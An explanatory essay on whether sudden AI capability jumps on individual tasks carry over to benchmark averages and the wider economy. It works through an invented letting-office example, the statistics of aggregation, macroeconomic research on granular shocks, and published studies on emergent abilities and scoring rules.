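# Do sudden AI capability jumps on single benchmarks carry over to the whole economy?

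## What counts as a jump, a task and an average

A new AI model sometimes succeeds on a single test that every model from a few months earlier failed, while average scores over hundreds of tests tend to rise without an obvious break. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which pattern is the better guide to the future of work. Some expect AI to take over groups of tasks abruptly, with little warning for the people who do them, while others expect it to improve at nearly everything at once. Much of the disagreement stems from measurement choices: what counts as one task, how to combine results on many tasks into one number, and what to plot on the horizontal axis.

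In an invented example, the staff of a letting office do ten tasks, including drafting leases, writing to tenants who owe rent, and reconciling the accounts. In January, AI gets each task right 5% of the time. Each month from February on, its accuracy on one more task jumps from 5% to 95%, while its accuracy on the others doesn't change.

| Month | Leases | Late-rent letters | Accounts | Average of all ten tasks |
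|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| February | 95% | 5% | 5% | 14% |
| March | 95% | 95% | 5% | 23% |
| June | 95% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| November | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The person who drafts leases sees a large jump in one month and no change in the other ten. The owner, who looks only at the average in the last column, sees a steady rise of nine points a month. Both are right, but the accounts clerk could not have used the average in June to predict that November was the month to worry about.

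### Tasks, benchmarks and thresholds

A task is a unit of work with a result that someone can judge, such as drafting a lease or fixing a software bug. The size of that unit is a choice. Research on work often starts from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. It separates "core" tasks, which are critical to an occupation, from "supplemental" ones.

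An entry in O\*NET describes a kind of work, so nobody can test an AI on it directly. Researchers have to write specific instances, such as a lease for a particular flat and tenant. AI output also varies from one run to the next, so they may try each instance several times. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt a "trial". A success rate on "drafting leases" is therefore an average over instances and trials, and a jump on one awkward kind of lease can be hidden in that average, just as a jump on leases can be hidden in the office's total.

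In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, also requires that a task not split trivially into independent pieces. Under this rule, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an AI reported problems from popular Python projects and runs each project's own tests on the proposed fix. According to Anthropic, scores on it rose from 40% to over 80% in one year.

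Aggregation combines many results into one number. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the usual method, which estimates each task's pass rate from repeated attempts and takes the mean of those estimates as the score. The letting office's average uses this method with equal weights. Suppose the owner instead weights tasks by hours, and the accounts take 55% of the working week while the other nine tasks take 5% each. The average then rises by 4.5 points a month until October and by 49.5 points in November, although the AI's results are the same under both weightings.

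Some benchmarks use all-or-nothing scores instead of averages. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents through simulated workdays and passes a run only if the agent meets every check in it. If the letting office required all ten tasks to be right on the same day, and errors were independent, its score would be 3% in October and 60% in November.

A task's threshold is the level of general ability at which a model's chance of success passes 50%. General ability here means some single measure of how well a model does across many tests. A capability jump is a large rise in success on a task, or a narrow set of tasks, over a small step in model scale, ability or release date. There is no agreed cut-off for "large" or "small", which is one reason people can disagree about whether the same curve shows a jump.

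The choice of vertical scale adds to the argument. Percentages run out at both ends, so statisticians often work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 95% chance about 2.9, and a 5% chance about −2.9. Adding one unit raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. If a model's log-odds on some task rise at a constant rate δ, its success rate p rises at a rate of δ × p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and tiny near 0% or 100%. Steady progress in log-odds therefore shows up in percentages as little change, then a rapid rise, then little change again. The office's tasks move by 5.9 log-odds units in one month and would count as jumps on either scale, though real cases are often less clear.

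### Sudden and fast

"Sudden" describes the shape of a climb, and "fast" describes how long it takes. If AI became able to do one of the letting office's ten tasks each year, still within a single month, progress would be sudden for each worker but slow for the office. If its scores on all ten tasks instead rose together by nine points a month, no month would stand out for any worker, yet AI could do nearly everything by November.

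Published figures often show how fast a capability improved but not whether the improvement was sudden or gradual. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the share of research assignments its agents finished without human help, among those that would take a person two to four hours, rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is fast, but two estimates seven months apart cannot show whether the rise was sudden.

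Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the horizontal axis. Suppose success on leases rises sharply between a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 12 billion. This is a jump when plotted against model size, but the lease clerk experiences a gradual change if developers spend two years working through the sizes in between. Release dates can also make smooth progress in the laboratory look sudden, because users get the improvements only when a new model is released.

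The third common axis is hours of human work. A success-duration curve relates AI success to the time a task takes a person, and its slope is the change in the log-odds of success for a task ten times longer. The curve describes one model, or one group of models, at a single point in time, so forecasting a date also requires knowing how quickly the curve is moving. METR tracks this movement with the time horizon, the human task length at which it predicts a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

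Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon grows tenfold every twenty months. If the log-odds of success fall by 3 for each tenfold increase in task length, then the log-odds for a task of any fixed length rise by 3 in those twenty months, and its success rate takes a little over three years to go from 5% to 95%. If the log-odds fall by only 0.3 for each tenfold increase in length, the same improvement takes about 33 years. Without knowing this slope, it is hard to tell how growing time horizons will affect people's work.

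### Two meanings of a 50% success rate

In June the letting office's average was 50%. That number could describe an AI that does every task correctly half the time, or one that always does half the tasks correctly and always fails at the rest. (The office in June is very nearly the all-or-nothing case.)

| | Every task succeeds half the time | Half the tasks always succeed, half never do |
|---|---|---|
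| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Right at least once in three tries, averaged over tasks | 87.5% | 50% |
| Right three times in a row, averaged over tasks | 12.5% | 50% |
| Tasks the office can hand over unchecked | None of ten | Five of ten |
| What a worker can expect | To keep every task and check AI drafts | To lose a task outright or notice no change |
| What happens when the average reaches 60% | Every task fails a little less often | One more task changes hands |

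Real systems fall between the columns. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task only six times, so a model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would still pass all six runs slightly more than half the time.

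The simulated workdays in CoworkerBench show the same mixture in office work. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, passed 68.2% of single runs. If it had the same chance of passing every workday, it would have passed all three attempts on about 32% of workdays and at least one attempt on about 97%. If it always passed some workdays and always failed the rest, both figures would have been 68.2%. Barres and colleagues report 50.0% and 84.0%, close to halfway between the two cases. In one workday with mixed results, the agent plays a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser. On one run it does everything correctly, but on the other two it offers the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager has agreed. While building the benchmark, the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once, so these workdays are probably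 harder than a random sample of office work.

There is an exact way to say how far a score leans towards either column. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) divides the variance of repeated results into a part between tasks and a part within tasks. For pass-or-fail results, with pᵢ as the success rate on task i and p̄ as the average over equally weighted tasks:

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ across tasks + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

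When the average is 50%, the left side is 0.25. All of this comes from run-to-run luck if every task is a coin toss, and from differences between tasks if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. In METR's GPT-5 example, two-thirds comes from differences between tasks, assuming the mixed third averages a 50% success rate.

Few headline scores come with this breakdown. The rise on SWE-bench Verified from 40% to over 80% might mean that most bugs became about twice as likely to get fixed, or that two bugs in five went from almost never being fixed to almost always being fixed. Only repeated runs on the same bugs can show which happened. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents (2026)* suggests reporting such runs by grouping tasks into those an agent solves consistently, those it solves inconsistently and those it never solves.

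### Crashing waves and rising tides

The names for the two views of progress come from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study of workers' judgments of AI output. The study treats the two patterns as ends of a continuum.

In a crashing wave, AI goes abruptly from failure to success on a narrow set of tasks, and later does the same on another set. The usual argument for expecting waves is that long jobs are chains of steps, so a modest improvement on each step can make many longer jobs feasible. If one fatal error spoils a job, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a fifty-step job about once in 200 attempts, while a model at 99% will finish it about 60% of the time.

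In a rising tide, AI improves continuously on many tasks at once. One reason to expect this is that a lot of office work can be usable despite mistakes, such as a memo with one weak paragraph, so success rates need not fall sharply as tasks get longer. In MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit*, Matthias Mertens contrasts this with a crashing wave at a beach, where "a few people suddenly get knocked over", whereas a tide rises around everyone.

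Mertens and colleagues point out that a tide can still be quick, and it leaves fewer tasks unaffected. A wave can also take years. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view*, a summary from the group that ran the study, describes surges from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". Someone who takes "sudden" to mean from one year to the next could call the same climb a tide.

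Every task in the letting office moves in a wave, yet the average across them is smooth, so a smooth average is poor evidence against waves. A jump on one task is equally poor evidence that waves are the general rule, because someone chose that task from thousands.

Whether AI ability jumps, whether a jump on one task carries over to other tasks, and whether the economy responds are three separate questions. The letting office example was built so that ability jumps every month and the jumps never spread. In real work, AI's success can vary widely between tasks even within one employer. For its own research, OpenAI estimated 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes. These estimates cover a single moment, so they can't show whether a gain in monitoring would carry over to writing serving code, but the gap between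 them makes it unwise to assume it would.

Whether the economy responds depends on both capability, which is what AI can do under stated test conditions, and adoption, which is what people and firms use it for. Mertens and colleagues say they measured capability. Their survey gave each model all the information a task required, which a real office might find expensive to assemble or illegal to share, and it left out the cost of deployment. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its tasks suit a newcomer with little context, come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clearer success criteria than most paid work. Barres and colleagues also cite the economist Luis Garicano's point that "the task is not the job", since a firm hires someone for a bundle of tasks.

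AI adoption need not happen at the same pace as improvements in capability. Suppose AI success on leases rises by a percentage point a month for years, but the office's insurer accepts AI leases only once the success rate exceeds 95%. The lease clerk loses the work on a single day, although the AI's ability never jumped. If ability instead jumps in February, but ten thousand letting offices renew their software contracts on different dates over the next five years, employment of lease clerks declines gradually. Nobody could tell from the employment figures alone whether the AI's ability had jumped or risen gradually.

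## Theory: how averaging hides jumps, and when it cannot

The letting office's average was smooth because its ten tasks jumped in ten different months. The same can happen with thousands of tasks. How smooth the average is depends on how steep each task's curve is and how far apart the thresholds are.

### From steep curves to a shallow average

Let c be a model's general ability and bᵢ the threshold of task i. Suppose success on the task follows a cumulative normal curve of width t:

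pᵢ(c) = Φ((c − bᵢ) / t)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. It rises from almost 0 to almost 1 in an S shape, much like the logistic curve behind log-odds, but it makes the algebra easier. A small t makes the curve steep, which produces a jump.

Φ(x) is also the probability that a random draw Z from a standard bell curve falls below x. So the model succeeds whenever Z < (c − bᵢ)/t, or equivalently, whenever bᵢ + tZ < c. Each attempt therefore has an effective threshold of bᵢ + tZ, which is the task's own threshold plus luck with a standard deviation of t.

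Now suppose that the thresholds themselves follow a bell curve across tasks, with mean m and standard deviation s. Pick a task at random and let the model try it once. The effective threshold is the sum of two independent normal variables. Their variances add, so the sum is normal with mean m and standard deviation √(t² + s²). The average success rate over all tasks is the probability that this sum is below c:

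average(c) = Φ((c − m) / √(t² + s²))

Take t = 0.1 and s = 1. Φ rises from 10% to 90% over about 2.56 widths, so each task makes that climb over 0.26 units of ability, while the average needs 2.58 units, about ten times as many. When the average is at 50%, about 45% of tasks have a success rate below 10%, another 45% are above 90%, and only about 10% are in between.

The next table keeps s = 1 and makes the single-task curves gentler.

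| Width of one task's curve (t) | Ability gain that takes one task from 10% to 90% | Ability gain that takes the average from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 2.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 2.87 |
| 1.0 | 2.56 | 3.62 |

Making each task's curve five times wider, from 0.1 to 0.5, widens the average curve by only 11%. The noise in a real benchmark would make these cases very hard to distinguish using the average alone.

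Repeated runs of one model are more informative, because the amount of run-to-run luck depends on t. Under these assumptions, when the average is 50%, the share of the variance in pass-or-fail results that comes from differences between tasks is

(2/π) × arcsin(s² / (s² + t²))

For t = 0.1 and s = 1, this is 91%. In METR's GPT-5 example it was about two-thirds, which implies that t is roughly 0.39 times s. A single task would then climb a little under three times as steeply as the average, rather than ten times. This is a rough estimate from one model on tasks of similar length. Thresholds probably vary more across tasks of all lengths, which would widen the gap.

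The smoothing doesn't depend on bell curves. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form for curves of any shape, provided that shape is roughly the same across tasks. The slope of the average curve is then the slope of a single task's curve, averaged over the distribution of thresholds (a convolution). If the thresholds are spread widely enough, their distribution almost entirely determines the shape of the average curve.

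Wang and colleagues tested this on tokens, the words and word fragments that language models learn to predict. A model's error on a typical token stays high for a while, drops sharply, and then levels off. They measured when each token's drop happened across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Combining those times with one shared shape for the drop closely reproduced the slope of the smooth total error. This is direct evidence that steep drops can add up to a smooth total in real models, but it tells us little about jobs, because predicting single tokens is not paid work in itself.

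The steps may come at different times because some skills are useful more often than others in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a theory by Michaud and colleagues in which models learn discrete units of capability, each of which may emerge abruptly. Because the units occur at different frequencies in the data, the total error can still fall smoothly. Smooth averages can also have other causes. *EdgeBench* (2026) derives a smooth average from a model in which partial results on a task unlock further ones.

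### Tasks that jump together

A jump still appears in the average if many tasks have nearly the same threshold, if general ability itself jumps, or if a few tasks make up much of the total weight.

The average rose gradually in the example above only because s was ten times t. If s were also 0.1, the average would go from 10% to 90% over 0.36 units of ability, nearly as steeply as a single task. It is easier to imagine only some tasks clustering. Suppose 30% of office tasks depend on reading scanned documents, and their thresholds cluster around the middle of the scale with a standard deviation of 0.05. The other 70% are spread out as before. As ability passes the cluster, the average gains 32 percentage points over about 0.29 units of ability, compared with 11 without the cluster.

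The second possibility involves a common factor, an underlying ability that moves scores on many tasks together. This is c in the derivation. If a new release raises c from half a unit below the mean threshold to half a unit above it, the average jumps from 31% to 69%, even though the spread of thresholds hasn't changed.

These two kinds of jump look different on a graph. With a cluster of thresholds, the average rises steeply over part of the curve when plotted against ability. A leap in ability doesn't make that curve any steeper, but leaves a gap between two of its points. The average then appears to jump only when plotted against release date or spending.

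### How surprising a period can be

For a forecaster, the question is how much the number of jumps varies from one period to the next. Suppose each of N tasks has a 5% chance of jumping in a given quarter. On average 5% of the tasks jump, but the actual share varies around that. The variance for one task is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the average correlation between pairs of tasks is ρ, adding up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances and dividing by N² gives

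variance of the share = 0.0475 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the first doesn't depend on N, so adding tasks removes only the independent part of the variation.

| Number of tasks | Standard deviation if tasks are independent | Standard deviation if the correlation is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 points | 21.8 points |
| 10 | 6.9 points | 11.5 points |
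| 100 | 2.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 points | 9.7 points |

In about nineteen quarters out of twenty, between 36 and 64 of 1,000 independent tasks will jump. A forecaster, like the accounts clerk, can predict the total quite well without knowing which tasks will jump.

Even a correlation of 0.2 can mean a very uneven history. For example, the correlation is 0.2 if 2.8% of tasks jump in ordinary quarters and 47% jump in a burst about one quarter in twenty. Someone who watched ten quarters would have a 60% chance of seeing no burst, and might reasonably conclude that progress was slow and steady.

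The Federal Reserve's index of US industrial production is a weighted average over many sectors, but the ups and downs of individual sectors don't cancel out in it because they are correlated. Foerster, Sarte and Watson (2008), in *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks*, divided the index into 117 sectors and measured how much of its movement came from sectors moving together. From 1984 to 2007, the index's quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points at an annual rate. When they left out the covariance between sectors, this fell to 1.5.

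The same study shows how averaging raises the share of variation that comes from common factors. After 1984, these factors explained only 19% of the quarterly variation in the median sector, but about 90% in the whole index. Someone studying one sector at a time could easily have dismissed them as minor. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to conclude that a broad jump is impossible because individual tasks mostly improve independently of one another.

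However, a common factor can start in a single sector, because a shock there can spread to the sector's customers and look like a shock to every sector. After adjusting for supply links, Foerster and colleagues attributed about 12% of the index's volatility before 1984 to shocks in particular sectors, and about 30% afterwards.

### When a few items carry much of the total

Macroeconomists studied this problem long before AI benchmarks existed, because they wanted to know why economies boom and slump. A strike at one firm or an invention at another seems too small to matter nationally, and such independent events should cancel out. Carvalho (2014), in *From Micro to Macro via Production Networks*, traces this diversification argument back at least to Robert Lucas's *Understanding business cycles* (1977). The more finely we divide the economy, the more completely local disturbances should average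 out. If they do, business cycles must come from something that affects many producers at once.

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) illustrates the averaging argument with numbers before disputing it. In its example, an economy has a million firms of equal size, and each firm's output varies independently with a standard deviation of 12% a year. The standard deviation of total output is then 12% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012%. Actual economies fluctuate by around 1%, so independent shocks to firms of equal size are far too small to explain business cycles.

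Gabaix's objection is that firms are nowhere near equal. If they all have the same volatility σ and their shocks are independent, then

volatility of total output = σ × h, where h = √(sum of squared shares)

With N equal firms, h is 1/√N, which is Lucas's case. But real firm sizes have a fat tail, meaning a few firms are enormous. In the pattern that fits US firms well, the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third-largest about a third, and so on. With this pattern, volatility falls roughly in proportion to 1/ln N as N grows. Going from a thousand firms to a million divides 1/√N by about 32 but only halves 1/ln N.

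Gabaix measures each firm's share as its sales divided by GDP, which gives an h of 5.3% for the United States in 2008. The formula would give the same value for an economy of about 356 equal firms, although the US has millions of firms. Multiplying h by 12% implies that shocks to individual firms alone make productivity growth vary by about 0.63 percentage points a year. In the historical data, shocks specific to the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth. Smaller economies can depend even more on one company. Gabaix cites an OECD estimate that Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth in 2000.

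The formula also works for tasks, with each task's weight in place of the firm's share. Suppose one task out of 1,000 carries 20% of the total weight, and the other 999 divide the rest equally. If each still has an independent 5% chance of jumping each quarter, the standard deviation of the weighted share that jumps rises from 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points. The standard deviation understates how sudden the change can be. In 19 quarters out of 20, on average, the heavy task doesn't jump and the total looks as smooth as before, but in the remaining quarter that task adds 20 percentage points.

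Unequal weights don't always matter this much. When Foerster and colleagues recalculated the industrial index with equal weights for every sector, its volatility barely changed. If anything, it rose slightly, because larger sectors tended to have steadier growth. This result is compatible with Gabaix's argument, which is about firms. A single bad product launch can hurt a large firm, even though the ups and downs of the many firms in a large sector may partly cancel.

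The same caution applies to AI and work, where a heavily weighted item such as "customer service" is a bundle of many smaller tasks with different thresholds. Its curve is already an average, so it is probably shallow. Even when weights are concentrated, a jump appears in the overall average only if the heavy item behaves as a single task. We assumed that the accounts in the letting office did. It makes sense to split a heavy item into its parts and check whether they improve at the same time before treating its weight as a warning sign.

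Supply links can make a small sector affect total output more than its weight suggests. *Aggregate Fluctuations and the Network Structure of Intersectoral Trade* (Carvalho, 2010) compares economies with 5 and 500 sectors, holding the volatility of each sector fixed. If every sector supplies every other equally, moving from 5 to 500 sectors cuts the variance of total output a hundredfold. With a few hub suppliers, as in US data, the same move only halves the variance. A later paper by Carvalho gives the example of a breakthrough in making semiconductors, which lowers costs for makers of electronic components, then for makers of computers and other equipment. Someone looking only at national totals would think the whole economy had become more productive at once, although only one technology had improved.

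A basic skill, such as reading tables correctly, might act as a hub for AI in a similar way. If hundreds of office tasks are waiting for that skill and nothing else, their thresholds will cluster. If each also needs something different, improving the hub will have much less effect. (Production in which tasks multiply one another's value is a separate matter, because the total is then no longer a weighted average.)

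### Finding jumps behind a smooth average

The easiest way to look for jumps is to check the slope of the average for a bump, but this catches only large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that most transitions during training are too small to show up this way, so a slope without a bump isn't evidence that none occurred. It recommends measuring each capability separately at every saved stage of training. For released models, the equivalent is to run the same tasks on every version and record the results for each task separately.

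Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use a simple measure of when a curve f breaks upwards. At each point in training x, they compare the change over the next stretch of length d with the change over the previous one:

[f(x + d) − f(x)] − [f(x) − f(x − d)]

The break is the point where this difference is greatest. In the letting office, with d set to one month, the difference for late-rent letters is 90 points in February, just before the curve jumps. The difference for the office's average is zero in every month from February to October, because the average rises by nine points each month.

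However, task-level curves are noisy, and noise can look like a jump. Suppose 1,000 tasks each have a true success rate of 50% on both an old and a new model. If a tester runs each task once per model, about 250 tasks will go from failure to success by luck. With six runs per model, about 12 will appear to rise from at most one success to at least five. About as many will appear to fall by as much, so if apparent jumps greatly outnumber apparent drops, luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

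If each model release adds more than 0.26 units of ability, a task with t = 0.1 can go from 10% to 90% between one release and the next. Nobody could then use release results alone to tell a steep but continuous curve from a true break. Testing intermediate versions, which developers usually have, would help.

The distribution of changes across tasks is useful even with only two models. A rise of nine points in the office's average could mean that all ten tasks gained nine points, or that one gained 90 and the rest gained nothing. A histogram of the ten changes separates these cases. For claims that one model beats another, *Position* (Oh, 2026) recommends some statistics that also separate them. One is the share of tasks on which the higher-scoring model does better. Another is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would erase its lead. In the office, both would be 100% if every task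 had gained nine points, and 10% if a single task had produced the whole gain.

Oh applied such tests to ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner failed at least one test because its lead was small compared with the variation between tasks, it didn't win consistently, or its lead depended on a small share of the tasks. Many of these comparisons are between rivals rather than successive versions of one system, so the result doesn't estimate how often progress comes in jumps. But it does show that an average gain is often weak evidence about the typical task.

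Adding more tasks may not solve the problem. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam for language models, Oh found that comparisons failed the tests about equally often whether the average included seven subjects or all 57. So the number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how widely a gain is shared.

Averages over subgroups of tasks are less noisy than single-task scores, and they preserve a jump if the tasks in the group jump together. If 200 of 1,000 tasks go from 5% to 95% at once, the average for those 200 rises by 90 points, while the overall average rises by 18. But the groups are hard to choose. Grouping tasks by occupation, for example, will hide a jump in reading scanned documents if every occupation has a few tasks that require it.

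Kangaslahti and colleagues ran into this difficulty with a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the sums by the shape of their error curves, the groups corresponded to digit positions but didn't reveal the skill of carrying a digit, because a single sum can depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. They found that skill only after splitting the progress on each example by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving.

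An employer usually can't look inside a model like that, but can score the steps of a task separately. But someone who tries enough groups will eventually find one that seems to jump, so it's important to check the grouping on new tasks before believing it.

### Jumps that the scoring creates

An average can also jump when the AI has not changed. A model that succeeds on 20% of a benchmark's 50 hard tasks and 80% of its 50 easy ones scores 50%. If the organisers replace 25 of the hard tasks with easy ones, the same model scores 65%. Changing the weights can have the same effect, for instance when a statistical agency updates the hours it assigns to each task. Comparing models only on tasks that appear in both versions, with the same weights, avoids the problem.

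Pass marks create false jumps in another way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes a benchmark that reports only whether an underlying score has reached a fixed mark. The score improves smoothly with scale, but the reported result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point. If the letting office's owner calls AI "ready" once its average reaches 80%, it goes from unready in September, at 77%, to ready in October, at 86%, even though the average rises by the same nine points every month.

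A pass mark on a single task has the same effect, so even a task-level jump may hide gradual progress. A model may get steadily closer to a working program for months while every attempt fails to compile. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, accuracy is often the right final measure but a poor guide to this progress. Partial scores, such as the number of errors left in the program, could give a programmer some warning of the jump, but they wouldn't make the programs usable any earlier.

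## Experiments that set single-task curves beside their average

Researchers began to ask in 2022 whether real models behave like the letting office. At the time, developers usually improved a language model by making it larger, and they could forecast the benefit well. As they added parameters, training text and computing power in the right proportions, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, fell along a smooth power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic). Success on particular tasks often didn't improve as smoothly.

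### Abrupt tasks under a smooth loss

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares performance on single tasks with the average across tasks. Its clearest example of a sudden jump is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, but the 280-billion version scored 60%.

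Any one task makes up a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the total barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

However, the largest GPT-3 model has 13 times as many parameters as the next one down, so the results can't show whether addition improved suddenly or gradually between those sizes. The example therefore meets only part of the definition of a capability jump, because the large rise did not happen over a small step in scale.

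In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent. By this definition, nobody could have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. The size at which an ability appeared differed between model families. Accuracy on simple arithmetic jumped at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA.

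One of their cases shows that a flat line can be misleading. Word in Context tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed.

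Wei and colleagues also found signs of progress before the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, small models scored close to chance, but the probability they gave to the correct answers was already improving, which the scoring rule did not capture. Wei and colleagues thought the scoring rule was at best part of the explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

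### How exact-match scoring delays a rise

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring rules explain far more than that. The usual rule for arithmetic is exact match, which gives full credit for a perfect answer and nothing otherwise. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, then

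exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

To show what this does to a smooth trend, they let p rise with the number of parameters N:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

The next table uses c = 1 billion and α = −0.5, values chosen for illustration.

| Parameters | One token right | Wrong tokens in a five-token answer | Five-token answer fully right | Twenty-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
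| 1 billion | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 10 billion | 73% | 1.4 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 14% |
| 1,000 billion | 97% | 0.2 | 85% | 53% |

Most of the improvement in individual tokens happens before the model passes 10 billion parameters, but the last column shows no change until then.

In this formula, longer answers shift the accuracy curve to the right on a logarithmic axis of model size without making it steeper, because raising p to the power L has the same effect as multiplying c by L^(1/|α|). With these values, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to do as well on five-token answers as on single tokens, and 400 times as many for twenty-token answers. Exact match therefore delays the rise in accuracy. The rise looks sudden because the early part of the curve is too close to zero to see, and because developers test only a few model sizes.

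The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of GPT-3's per-digit accuracy in addition. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, per-digit accuracy was below 22% in the small models, 43% at 13 billion parameters and 93% at 175 billion. Partial credit would remove the impression that the small models had learned nothing, but there would still be a large gain between the two biggest models.

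Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models that they could query. They kept the models' answers but scored them by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, instead of by exact match. With this score, the jumps became steady improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right. Small tests can easily miss this ability, because a model with a 3% chance of answering each question correctly has about a 54% chance of scoring zero on a test of 20.

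"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines published claims of sudden jumps on BIG-Bench. Over 92% of the hand-labelled jumps appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. For LaMDA, jumps under the multiple-choice rule disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports. A network that steadily improved at recognising single handwritten characters appeared to jump when they gave it credit only for getting every character in a set right.

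Selection may have increased the number of claimed jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, which researchers can score with about 40 metrics for about 10 model families. Some of these nearly 90,000 combinations will look like jumps by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models. They also accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and that human judgment might have thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. An accountant who needs a correct total, for example, gains little from a model that gets four digits out of five right. It isn't clear that anyone can predict the all-or-nothing result from the smooth measure, and researchers may identify the right smooth measure only after they have seen the jump.

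### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, changed both the score and the horizontal axis. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted results on 12 tests against each model's loss instead of its size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses matched.

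On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a comparable Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of maths word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave the correct option and the Brier score. On both measures, the models did no better than guessing before reaching the same threshold.

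They argue that the earlier improvement in Brier score wasn't progress on the task. Suppose a model answers every four-option question with complete confidence in option A. If the correct answers are spread evenly, its average Brier score is 1.5 (lower is better). A model that always gives each option 25% scores half that, 0.75, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A model has to score below 0.75 to show any knowledge of the subject.

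Du and colleagues applied this reasoning to four tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. Only the largest model beat chance, which again looks like a threshold. This reading depends on their guess that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options.

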